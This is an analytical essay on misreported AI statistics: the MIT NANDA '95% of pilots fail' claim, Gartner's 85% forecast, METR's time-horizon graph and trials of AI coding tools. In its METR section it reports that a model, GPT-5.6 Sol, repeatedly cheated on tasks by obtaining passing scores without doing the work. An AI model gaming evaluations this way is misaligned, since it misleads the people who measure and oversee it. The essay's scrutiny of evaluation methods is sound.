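According to a note beside the chart, its figures come from individual interviews rather than official company reporting, so the base is probably the 52 organisations. Five per cent of 52 is 2.6, so the widely quoted 95% figure seems to describe two or three companies that had succeeded and about 50 that had not, most of which had never run a pilot.

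Three successes out of 52 organisations is 5.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 16% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. With two successes, the interval is 1% to 13%. The corrected figure of 25% is even less certain, because only about ten of the organisations had piloted a custom tool. Two successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 51%, and three out of ten with 11% to 60%. The 25% corrects the headline's arithmetic, but it is very weak evidence about companies in general.

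These ranges also assume that the researchers chose the organisations at random, which they did not. Challapally and colleagues warn that firms willing to discuss their difficulties with AI may differ from firms that declined, which could bias the sample towards either bold or cautious adopters. They also call the findings preliminary in the notes on the second page. These warnings are sound, but most of them are in the small print around the charts or on page 24, and the first sentence of the summary includes none.

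### A distortion that began in the report

In that first sentence, 95% of organisations are getting "zero return". Two sentences later, the 5% is the share of "integrated AI pilots" that are extracting millions in value. Further on it is the share of custom tools that reach production, and then the share of enterprises that have built AI into their workflows at scale. Under the chart, Challapally and colleagues refer to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions".

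Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, blames headline writers for combining two narrow claims into one. But the MIT authors share the blame, because a journalist who wrote that 95% of pilots fail went only slightly beyond what they had written. Health reporters similarly repeated spin that was already in a paper's abstract.

The zero-return claim has even less support than the failure rate. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the report several times and could not work out where the figure came from. Werbach (2025) points out in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* that the interviewers had a question about return on investment, so the report could have included the number of people who answered no. He asked Project NANDA to release the data or retract the report. He added that the lack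 of evidence that most deployments fail does not show that they succeed, a caveat several other critics left out.

Two other figures in the report are hard to reconcile with 5%. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. The combined rate would then have to lie between 33% and 67%, which is above even the corrected 25%. But the table that follows labels its figures "% of Deployments", and they are 66% and 33%, which add up to 99%. They may therefore be shares of the successful deployments rather than success rates. If there were only three successes, two developed with partners and one built in-house would give those percentages. Challapally and colleagues could confirm or refute this guess by publishing the counts.

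### The newsletter and the stock market

The figure reached a wide public on Monday 18 August 2025 through CFO Daily, a newsletter for finance executives from the business magazine Fortune. Estrada (2025) headed the item *MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing*. Much of the text was accurate, including the authors' view that the trouble lay in how companies used the models and not in the models' quality. But three details differed from the report:

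- Estrada gave the sample as 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, about two and a half times the real total.
- Success became "rapid revenue acceleration", although a tool that cut costs or saved time could also qualify.
- In-house projects succeeded "one-third as often" as purchased tools. The report has 33% against 67%, which is half as often.

Estrada had interviewed Aditya Challapally, the lead author, and the larger sample may have come from that conversation or from another draft. Neither text explains it. The next day, in the same magazine, *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) gave the correct numbers. Fortune says it used generative AI for the first draft of that article and then had an editor check it. Two days after that, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) went back to 150 and 350 and repeated "one-third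 as often". The newsletter item still had the wrong sample ten months later.

Reporters who wanted to check the claim had some trouble getting the report. Project NANDA's site offered a request form in place of the document. Werbach filled it in, heard nothing, and eventually found a copy attached to someone's LinkedIn post. Rob Wiblin, a presenter of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in an episode that the report was not publicly available anywhere when the story spread (Wiblin, 2026). That slightly overstates the problem. On 19 August, Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) said the report was on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It gave both the correct sample and the 60%, 20% and 5%, though it didn't divide 5 by 20 either. The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore printed the same three percentages. The information needed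 to correct the headline was therefore public within a day or so.

MIT's name probably gave the figure more credibility than its evidence could have. Wiblin admits that he called it "the MIT study" like everyone else and pictured a peer-reviewed paper from a business school. Two of the four authors, a professor and a postdoctoral researcher, worked at MIT. Challapally was at Microsoft, and the fourth, Chris Pease, was a start-up founder. A note on the second page states that the views are the authors' own.

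Technology shares fell on Tuesday 19 August. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, lost 1.4%, the chipmaker Nvidia 3.5% and the software company Palantir 9.4%, according to Fortune (2025). Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, wrote that the report appeared to have partly triggered the sell-off, and also cited a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that investors might be caught in a bubble. Later accounts are bolder. For example, Wiblin's transcript has the heading "The AI myth that moved global markets".

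The evidence for that is mostly timing, the sort of evidence the Cardiff researchers found being turned into causal claims in health news. In *What tech pressure says about the AI trade*, the Swiss bank UBS cited the report as only a partial explanation for the fall. It also described investors moving out of fast-rising technology shares, and noted that nearly 70% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, ended the day higher. UBS was advising clients to stay invested in AI, so a mild explanation served its interests. Kahn, who had no shares to sell, reached a similar view, that investors were already looking for reasons to get out.

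### What the authors and their critics stood to gain

Challapally and colleagues conclude that generative AI stalls in companies because most tools do not remember, learn or adapt. They recommend agentic AI, and name NANDA among the frameworks that will determine which vendors help their customers succeed. They also warn that the time to choose is running out. According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing or selling AI agent technology. The report has no statement of competing interests, though its acknowledgements describe what NANDA builds.

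Kahn raised this possible incentive in the week of the story and saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results. That is hard to know because nobody outside NANDA has the raw answers, but readers can compare the report's conclusion with its charts. When the researchers asked people at the 52 organisations to rate the obstacles to expanding a pilot, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and worries about the quality of the model's output came second. In the summary, the researchers nonetheless write that the divide does not seem to come from model quality and that the core barrier is learning. Another chart gives this some support, since it shows users complaining that tools do not learn from feedback. The researchers gave most weight to this complaint, which their own technology addresses.

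The report's critics had interests too. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, sells access to a database of more than 130 cases in which companies reported gains from AI. Raynovich acknowledges that the database leans towards success, but argues that 95% of companies cannot be failing if some of the largest are succeeding. They could be, because a 5% success rate among 10,000 companies would still leave 500 successes, more than enough to fill the database.

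The blog post *The MIT Nanda "Gen AI Divide"* is by someone at Paid, a company whose staff think they know how to rescue failing pilots. It dismisses the 95% figure because it rests on only 52 organisations, and replaces it with a failure rate of 25 to 30% from Paid's own unpublished experience with more than 250 companies. Yet it accepts the 67% and 33% figures, which come from the same 52 organisations and favour buying from a vendor, because they match "our data exactly".

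80,000 Hours has a less commercial interest. It is a non-profit that advises people on careers and steers many of them towards work on the dangers of advanced AI. Its case is easier to make if AI is powerful and improving quickly, so a famous statistic about AI failing in companies is inconvenient. Wiblin's main corrections, on the wrong denominator, the handful of successes and the inflated sample, hold up when checked against the report. But Wiblin also says that "a quarter of custom applications of AI rapidly turn a profit". The quarter is a share of organisations, not of applications, and an organisation could qualify with a productivity gain and no profit.

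The publicity for the episode overstates the case more than the episode does. 80,000 Hours' *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026) says that the claim was wrong "not by accident" and that the data point the opposite way. In the recording, Wiblin concludes that the study is too weak to teach anyone anything new about AI, but he is sure that its authors sincerely believe in what they are building.

### Personal use, and what else the report got right

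The written summary of the episode also states that over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies regularly used tools like ChatGPT. Challapally and colleagues write that workers *at more than 90% of companies* reported regularly using personal AI tools for work, although only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. If one worker at each company says yes, the share of companies is 100%, even if nobody else there uses the tools. The slip came innocently from the chart next to that sentence in the paper, which is labeled "Employees who use LLMs regularly, 90%". (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) Three pages later, the paper puts personal use among knowledge workers at over 40%.

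As a share of companies, this is probably the most solid finding in the report. If the base is again 52 companies, the confidence interval around 90% runs from about 79% to 96%, a large majority even at the low end. The people interviewed were presumably more interested in AI than most, which would push the figure up. Lichtenberg made this finding the main story on 19 August and correctly described it as a share of companies, but the headline added that most of these workers were hiding their chatbots from the IT department, whereas the report's word was "often".

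The 5% can also be used fairly to describe how far custom AI tools had spread through business by early 2025, since a measure of adoption should count every organisation, including those that never tried one. It is accurate to say that about one organisation in 20 in a small sample had put a custom AI tool to successful use. The headline instead presented this adoption figure as the success rate of pilots.

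Other surveys can't be used to tell whether the report was too gloomy, because they measured different things. Kahn cites the consultancy Capgemini, which found in 2023 that 88% of pilots never reached production, and S&P Global, which found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. A survey connected with Wharton reported in October 2025 that about three-quarters of companies saw a positive return. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, compared that survey with the NANDA report and argued that the report reflects the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work, and companies' impatience, more than whether the technology works. Pilots are experiments, and few firms expect them to show up in the year's profits. Zava attributes the whole gap between 95% and three-quarters to definitions. Definitions must explain much of it, but the surveys also asked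 different people, and no one has shown that definitions explain all of it.

### A sales pitch with somebody else's failure in it

Many vendors found the statistic useful when they could blame customers for the failures and offer a solution. Ten days after the newsletter, Fortune published an article by Jake Loosararian, who runs a robotics company that builds AI software for heavy industry. Loosararian (2025) attributed the failures to weak data. Companies like his help industrial clients collect data. The AI Workforce Report, a newsletter from Avaamo, which sells AI agents, told readers that success rates "jumped to 67%" when companies bought complete solutions. "Jumped" implies that buying caused the success, but Challapally and colleagues warn in the same section of their report that firms that buy may simply be more capable. The consultancy DSE-Experts, in *95% of Enterprise AI Projects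 Fail. The 5% Do This*, cites "MIT data" for the failure rate and offers the framework that the successful 5% supposedly use.

Other retellings were not tied to a product. Within four days of the newsletter, a sponsored article in the Daily Herald (2025), a Utah newspaper, said that 95% of the companies putting money into AI were not "making a dime back". In July 2026, James (2026) presented the year-old figure as if it were new in *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered...*, on a science news site, and blamed the people deploying the technology. In September, Zava found that the original web address led to a request form, and said the number was still influencing budget meetings. On 2 November 2026, Blake (2026) reported the figure in the present tense in *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time*, although the fieldwork had ended 16 months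 earlier and companies had since gained far more capable models.

Blake also cites a newer survey by the consultancy Deloitte, giving its main figure as 25% of organisations. Six weeks earlier, The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) had given it as 25% of pilots. These cannot both be correct descriptions of the same result. The newspaper's version is more doubtful, because Deloitte polled more than 3,000 executives, who answer for their organisations.

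### The older claim that 85% of AI projects fail

An earlier claim, that 85% of AI projects fail, is usually credited to the research and advisory firm Gartner. In a February 2018 press release, Gartner predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes due to bias in data, algorithms or the teams" managing them. The release gives no measurement to support this forecast. The forecast was also about biased or mistaken results, which a project can produce while its owners consider it a success. In the accompanying survey, only 4% of chief information officers had any AI in use, so there were few projects to measure.

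Early coverage kept the original wording. Engineering News' *CIOs plan to implement AI, but should focus on learning* reported it as a prediction about erroneous outcomes. Later it became "85% of AI and machine learning projects fail to deliver". *Avoiding AI failure*, from the technical publisher Packt, tentatively traces this version to the release, though nobody can be certain of the origin. The new version kept the number and the verb "deliver" but no longer presented the claim as a forecast, and it left out the end date and the mention of bias.

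In August of 2022, the last year its forecast covered, Gartner (2022) reported a survey in which an average of 54% of AI projects went from pilot to production. This makes the popular version of the forecast look unlikely, but it does not refute the forecast itself, because a system can go into production and still give biased answers.

Gartner had also made the denominator error itself, but in AI's favor. Seven months after the 85% forecast, Gartner (2018) surveyed 307 online retailers and similar businesses that were using or piloting AI, and about 70% of them called their AI projects very or extremely successful. Gartner headlined the release with the claim that 70% of AI projects in digital commerce are successful, though the figure was a share of businesses.

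## The METR graph of how long a task AI can do

The most widely shared graph in AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models for abilities that could become dangerous, such as doing AI research without human help. Unlike Challapally and colleagues, who never settled what their 5% counted, METR defined its measure in one equation and put its data and code online, but people still misread the graph. Each dot is a model, placed by its release date and its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR measures task length by how long the task takes skilled humans.

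The dots on the graph rise steeply. *Against the METR graph*, from Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who wrote in 2025 that the graph was many people's "first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". It adds that people who post the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

### How METR computes a time horizon

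In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each result. One task, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

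METR first paid skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. It defined the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. For three attempts, this is the cube root of the three times multiplied together. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

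Each model then tried each task about eight times. A run succeeded if it reached a threshold based on human performance. Success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer, and the researchers summarised the fall for each model by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the task's length for humans. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that best match the model's results. (Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as p = σ((log h − log t) · β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).) If a task's length equals h, t / h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

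Suppose that the procedure gives an invented model an h of 120 minutes and a β of 0.86.

| Task length for humans | t / h | (t / h)^β | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 0.2 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 0.55 | 64% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 3.29 | 23% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. The gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

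Finally, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, assuming that horizons double at regular intervals. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the line more than the position of any one dot. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so a sample that happens to contain tasks that are easy for models raises every model's horizon. That shifts the line upwards but barely changes its slope.

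### What the horizon does not measure

Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, published a list of misreadings in a note for METR in January 2026. He still believed in the core results but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support.

An AI's time horizon is the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. Kwa first addressed the mistaken belief that it is how long an AI can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it updates the figures, says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore run for far less than two hours. Long running times don't prove a long horizon either. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many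 people could divide them up.

People also wrongly assume that they can hand an AI any task shorter than its horizon. The invented model above fails one time in five on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, and Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The 50% success rate is also an average, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager usually cannot tell which of these groups a particular two-hour task belongs to.

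Checking and repairing the work also takes time. Kwa expects that as horizons grow, AI will fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix, so a doubled horizon does not double the work people can hand over. Estimating the time saved requires studying people at work, as METR did in a randomised trial of coding tools.

A third mistake is to treat the horizon as one number for all kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for tasks that depend on seeing a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a one-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 36 to 90 seconds on those tasks. Kwa puts the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 at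 about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The month after Kwa's note, MIT Technology Review ran an article by Grace Huckins titled *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*. Sydney Von Arx of METR told Huckins that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. The essayist Derek Thompson, who quotes the remark, wrote a list of myths about the graph after speaking to METR staff. He concluded that AI would be more chaotic than sceptics think and less economically important than most enthusiasts predict.

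### Four hours and 49 minutes

In late 2025 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that, as far as anyone at METR knew, the true figure could be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* prints the estimate without the confidence interval, so a reader would naturally assume that METR can measure a model's ability to the minute.

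The top of the interval is about 11 times the bottom. That is three and a half doublings, or two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes lies inside the interval, although its dot is clearly lower on the graph.

The two models can still be distinguished despite the interval. An easy or hard sample of tasks shifts the estimates for all models in the same direction, so METR can compare models somewhat more precisely than it can measure any one of them. But Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last record. METR also said it did not think the upper limit reflected what Opus 4.5 could do, but the suite had too few long tasks to rule it out.

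Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported the interval and still reached a conclusion. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, but by early March already considered that prediction much too low.

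### Retellings compared with the paper

*The Autonomous Frontier* contains two other errors. It correctly explains that a one-hour task is one that a competent person finishes in about an hour, but then describes METR's question as "How long can the model keep working on its own?", the first misreading on Kwa's list. It also starts the trend at two minutes in 2019. Kwa and colleagues give two seconds for GPT-2, so the mistake makes the growth since then look 60 times smaller. The error was probably careless rather than deliberate, since it weakens the chapter's story of explosive growth.

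The essayist Dror Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, says above a chart of METR's figures that they refer to a 50% success rate on tests, not to every real-world job. But the caption below the chart says that the length of software work AI "can complete reliably" is increasing exponentially. A 50% success rate is not reliable, and if "reliably" means 80%, the horizons on the chart are four to six times too long. Poleg is right that the growth is exponential, since Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon.

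Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a news story on a British radio station's website, attributes to METR the claim that AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The quantity that doubles is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. If the invented model's horizon doubled to four hours, its predicted success would rise from 64% to 77% on a one-hour task and from 23% to 36% on an eight-hour task. That is a large improvement, but few people would call it twice as good.

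Research institutes also make mistakes, including Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its page *METR Time Horizons* calls a model's horizon the "longest task that the model can complete", just above an accurate account of the curve-fitting. That definition is wrong, since o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours.

Some people report METR's measure accurately but extrapolate a long way from it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superintelligent machines, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* treats the faster recent growth as a sign that artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most intellectual work, is probably about three years away, though it also expects growth to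 slow. The weak step is inferring general ability from tests on software tasks. Kwa notes that the AI Futures Project's model depends heavily on an assumption about how quickly doublings speed up, for which there is little data, and that changing it can move the date of the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The group is trying to persuade people to prepare for very capable AI soon, so readers should ask for that range whenever they see a single date.

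People who play down the graph also exaggerate. Marcus writes in the headline of *The latest AI scaling graph* that the graph "hardly makes sense", but a few lines later he says that some of it does. The investor and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on work that staff had given to AI. At 80% success, horizons in METR's terms were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But METR had not measured those horizons; Naam's source had inferred them from Epoch AI's index of general capability.

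A gap of that size also fits METR's warnings. It shows that people were wrong to treat a horizon measured on tidy tests as the horizon for office work, and Naam is right that some prominent forecasters came close to doing so, but it does not make the graph wrong. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is harder to reconcile with METR's work, because METR expects the length of the horizon to differ between fields but found similar exponential growth across them in its follow-up study.

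### Weaknesses in the measure itself

Someone who reads the paper correctly can still doubt that the horizon is a good measure. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies how to evaluate AI, told MIT Technology Review that a task is not necessarily harder because it takes longer. Copying out a phone book, for example, takes longer than proving a short theorem. Across the tasks Kwa and colleagues used, human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate, so length predicts difficulty fairly well on average. But when OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with success, and Kwa does not know why.

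The link between human time and difficulty for AI is also uneven within METR's own suite. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, METR's assumption held up fairly well. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Kwa had already agreed that a more flexible curve would be better, but kept the simple one partly because people could understand it and partly because the suite had too few tasks to fit a more complicated one.

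#### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, come with clear instructions and an automatic score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Performance on the messier tasks improved at a similar rate to performance on the less messy ones, though, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. They do not rule out slower progress on the full range of software engineering work.

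Automatic scoring also makes the models look better than they are. In March 2026 METR reported that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

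METR accepts most of this criticism. On its page of figures, it warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, and describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. Kwa adds that AI companies train their models on tasks that a program can score, so tests made of such tasks are likely to overestimate what models can do elsewhere. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original graph included only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, and that a public document described the pool they came from. A company could therefore train its model on similar problems without seeing the tasks themselves.

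#### Which people, and how quick they are

A model's time horizon depends on whose working time METR uses to measure the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues timed work on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore tells readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, not someone who knows the project.

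Smaller choices also affect the horizons. Kwa estimates that different conventions for handling human times could change them by more than a quarter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several such conventions. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a failure after three hours suggests that the task takes longer than three hours. If METR's human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which supports METR's claim that the slope is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could also make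 the slope wrong.

#### Too few long tasks

Kwa and colleagues built their suite for models that could do a few minutes' or hours' work. Kwa reports that the lengths of most of the longer tasks were estimated rather than measured by timing people, and that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, has warned that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Even after METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, only five took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In April 2026, Timothy B. Lee wrote in his newsletter article *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. Since May, METR's page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

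A model can also cheat, for example by getting a passing score without doing the work. METR's staff look for such runs and rescore them. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how they treated those runs. Metavert gives the horizon as about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A company's publicist could have chosen the 270-hour figure and still quoted METR accurately.

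### Whether the trend held

METR has changed its method several times since 2025. In January 2026 it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had affected the published figures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is a larger update that added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. The second half of its title says that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

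| Model | METR's estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No robust figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

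The last row comes from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report in The Information, a technology news site. It gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. As a rough check, the table shows about four and a half doublings, from 110 minutes to 40 hours, in at most 19 months, or a little over four months each. At the original seven-month pace, models would not have reached a working week until late 2027. So on software tasks that a program can score, the exponential trend has continued and sped up. Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that growth since 2024 might already be faster than the long-run average.

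Retellings of the new update also have problems. Faisal's headline leaves out the 50% success rate and the restriction to particular kinds of task. Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both say that the original graph showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four was the possible faster rate in 2024. The mistake makes the trend look steady when it has accelerated. Newsroom America based its article on summaries of a story in MIT Technology Review, so at least two retellings separated it from METR's text.

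Both articles also report weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal says that no model cleared the bar on work that depends on judgement, while Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If Newsroom America is right, models are improving at this kind of work too, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks without a checkable answer.

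## Two trials of AI coding tools with opposite results

METR's graph shows what AI models can do by themselves, but employers usually want to know how much faster their staff work with AI. Two randomised trials with programmers had opposite results. In a 2022 trial, programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task in less than half the time. In METR's own trial three years later, programmers took longer when they could use AI. Both results are probably right for the people and tasks in each trial, so an intermediary can mislead an audience by accurately quoting one and leaving out the other.

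### A toy web server

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested it on freelance programmers shortly before its general release. Two of the four authors worked for GitHub and one for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

Everyone in the trial had to write the same program, a "toy" web server in JavaScript that reads a request for a page and returns the page. It did not have to handle real network traffic. Participants could see the 12 automatic tests it had to pass, and they earned between $20 and $160 depending on how quickly they finished.

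Ninety-five programmers signed up, and the researchers randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Thirty-five in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from 21% to 89%.

The trial randomised 95 programmers but compared only the 70 who finished. If Copilot kept some weaker programmers from giving up, their slow times would make it look less useful than it was. The completion rates were close (78% and 70%), so this probably had little effect. The choice of task matters more. Peng and colleagues write that they did not study collaboration on large projects or examine the quality of the code.

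### Less time and more output

Productivity is output per hour, so a 55.8% cut in time per task raises productivity by 126%, not 55.8%. Someone who needs 71 minutes instead of 161 can do about 2.26 times as many such tasks in a day. In general, if the time for a task changes by a fraction S (negative when the task gets quicker), output per hour changes by 1 / (1 + S) − 1.

| Change in time per task | Change in output per hour |
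|---|---|
| 55.8% less | 126% more |
| 18% less | 22% more |
| 4% less | 4% more |
| 19% more | 16% less |

Peng and colleagues made this mistake themselves. They correctly report a 55.8% reduction in completion time, but a few paragraphs later, when they discuss the possible effect on the American economy, they call it "a 55.8% increase in productivity". *Generative AI's Impact on Developers*, from the marketing site Cut the SaaS, repeats the mistake as an "actual productivity boost of 56%". Someone selling Copilot would have no reason to make this mistake on purpose, since it cuts the measured effect by more than half.

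Vendors gained much more when the claim no longer mentioned the toy server. About two years after Copilot's release, GitHub wrote on its blog that the tool had helped developers "code up to 55% faster" in that time. The wording suggests two years of experience across many kinds of programming, and "up to" suggests a maximum, although 55.8% was an average.

*Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) went further, claiming strong evidence that Copilot greatly affects productivity "across a very broad range of use cases". Its evidence is the acceptance rate, or how often developers accept the tool's suggestions. But a developer can accept a suggestion and then spend half an hour repairing it. The paper defends the measure by noting that it correlates with how productive developers say they are, but METR's trial later gave reason to doubt such self-reports.

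In *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) found that the 55% figure was the most repeated productivity number in their sources, and that every later study of a broader group had found a smaller effect. In the largest peer-reviewed field trial they cite, which covered 4,867 developers at three organisations, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks a week. Michels and colleagues write that this "roughly halved" GitHub's figure, but the 55% is a fall in time and the 26% is a rise in output. GitHub's figure is equivalent to a 126% rise in output, so the field trial's effect was about a fifth as large. Some shrinkage was inevitable, because a working week includes meetings and other work that Copilot does not speed up.

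Some critics of GitHub's research also had something to sell. BlueOptima's *Debunking GitHub's Claims* fairly points out that GitHub profits when Copilot looks good, and calls BlueOptima's own study of more than 218,000 developers "entirely independent". BlueOptima has no stake in a particular coding assistant, as it says, but it sells software that measures programmers' work, so it gains when managers distrust vendors' figures and want their own measurements.

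### Sixteen developers on code they knew

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial of 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

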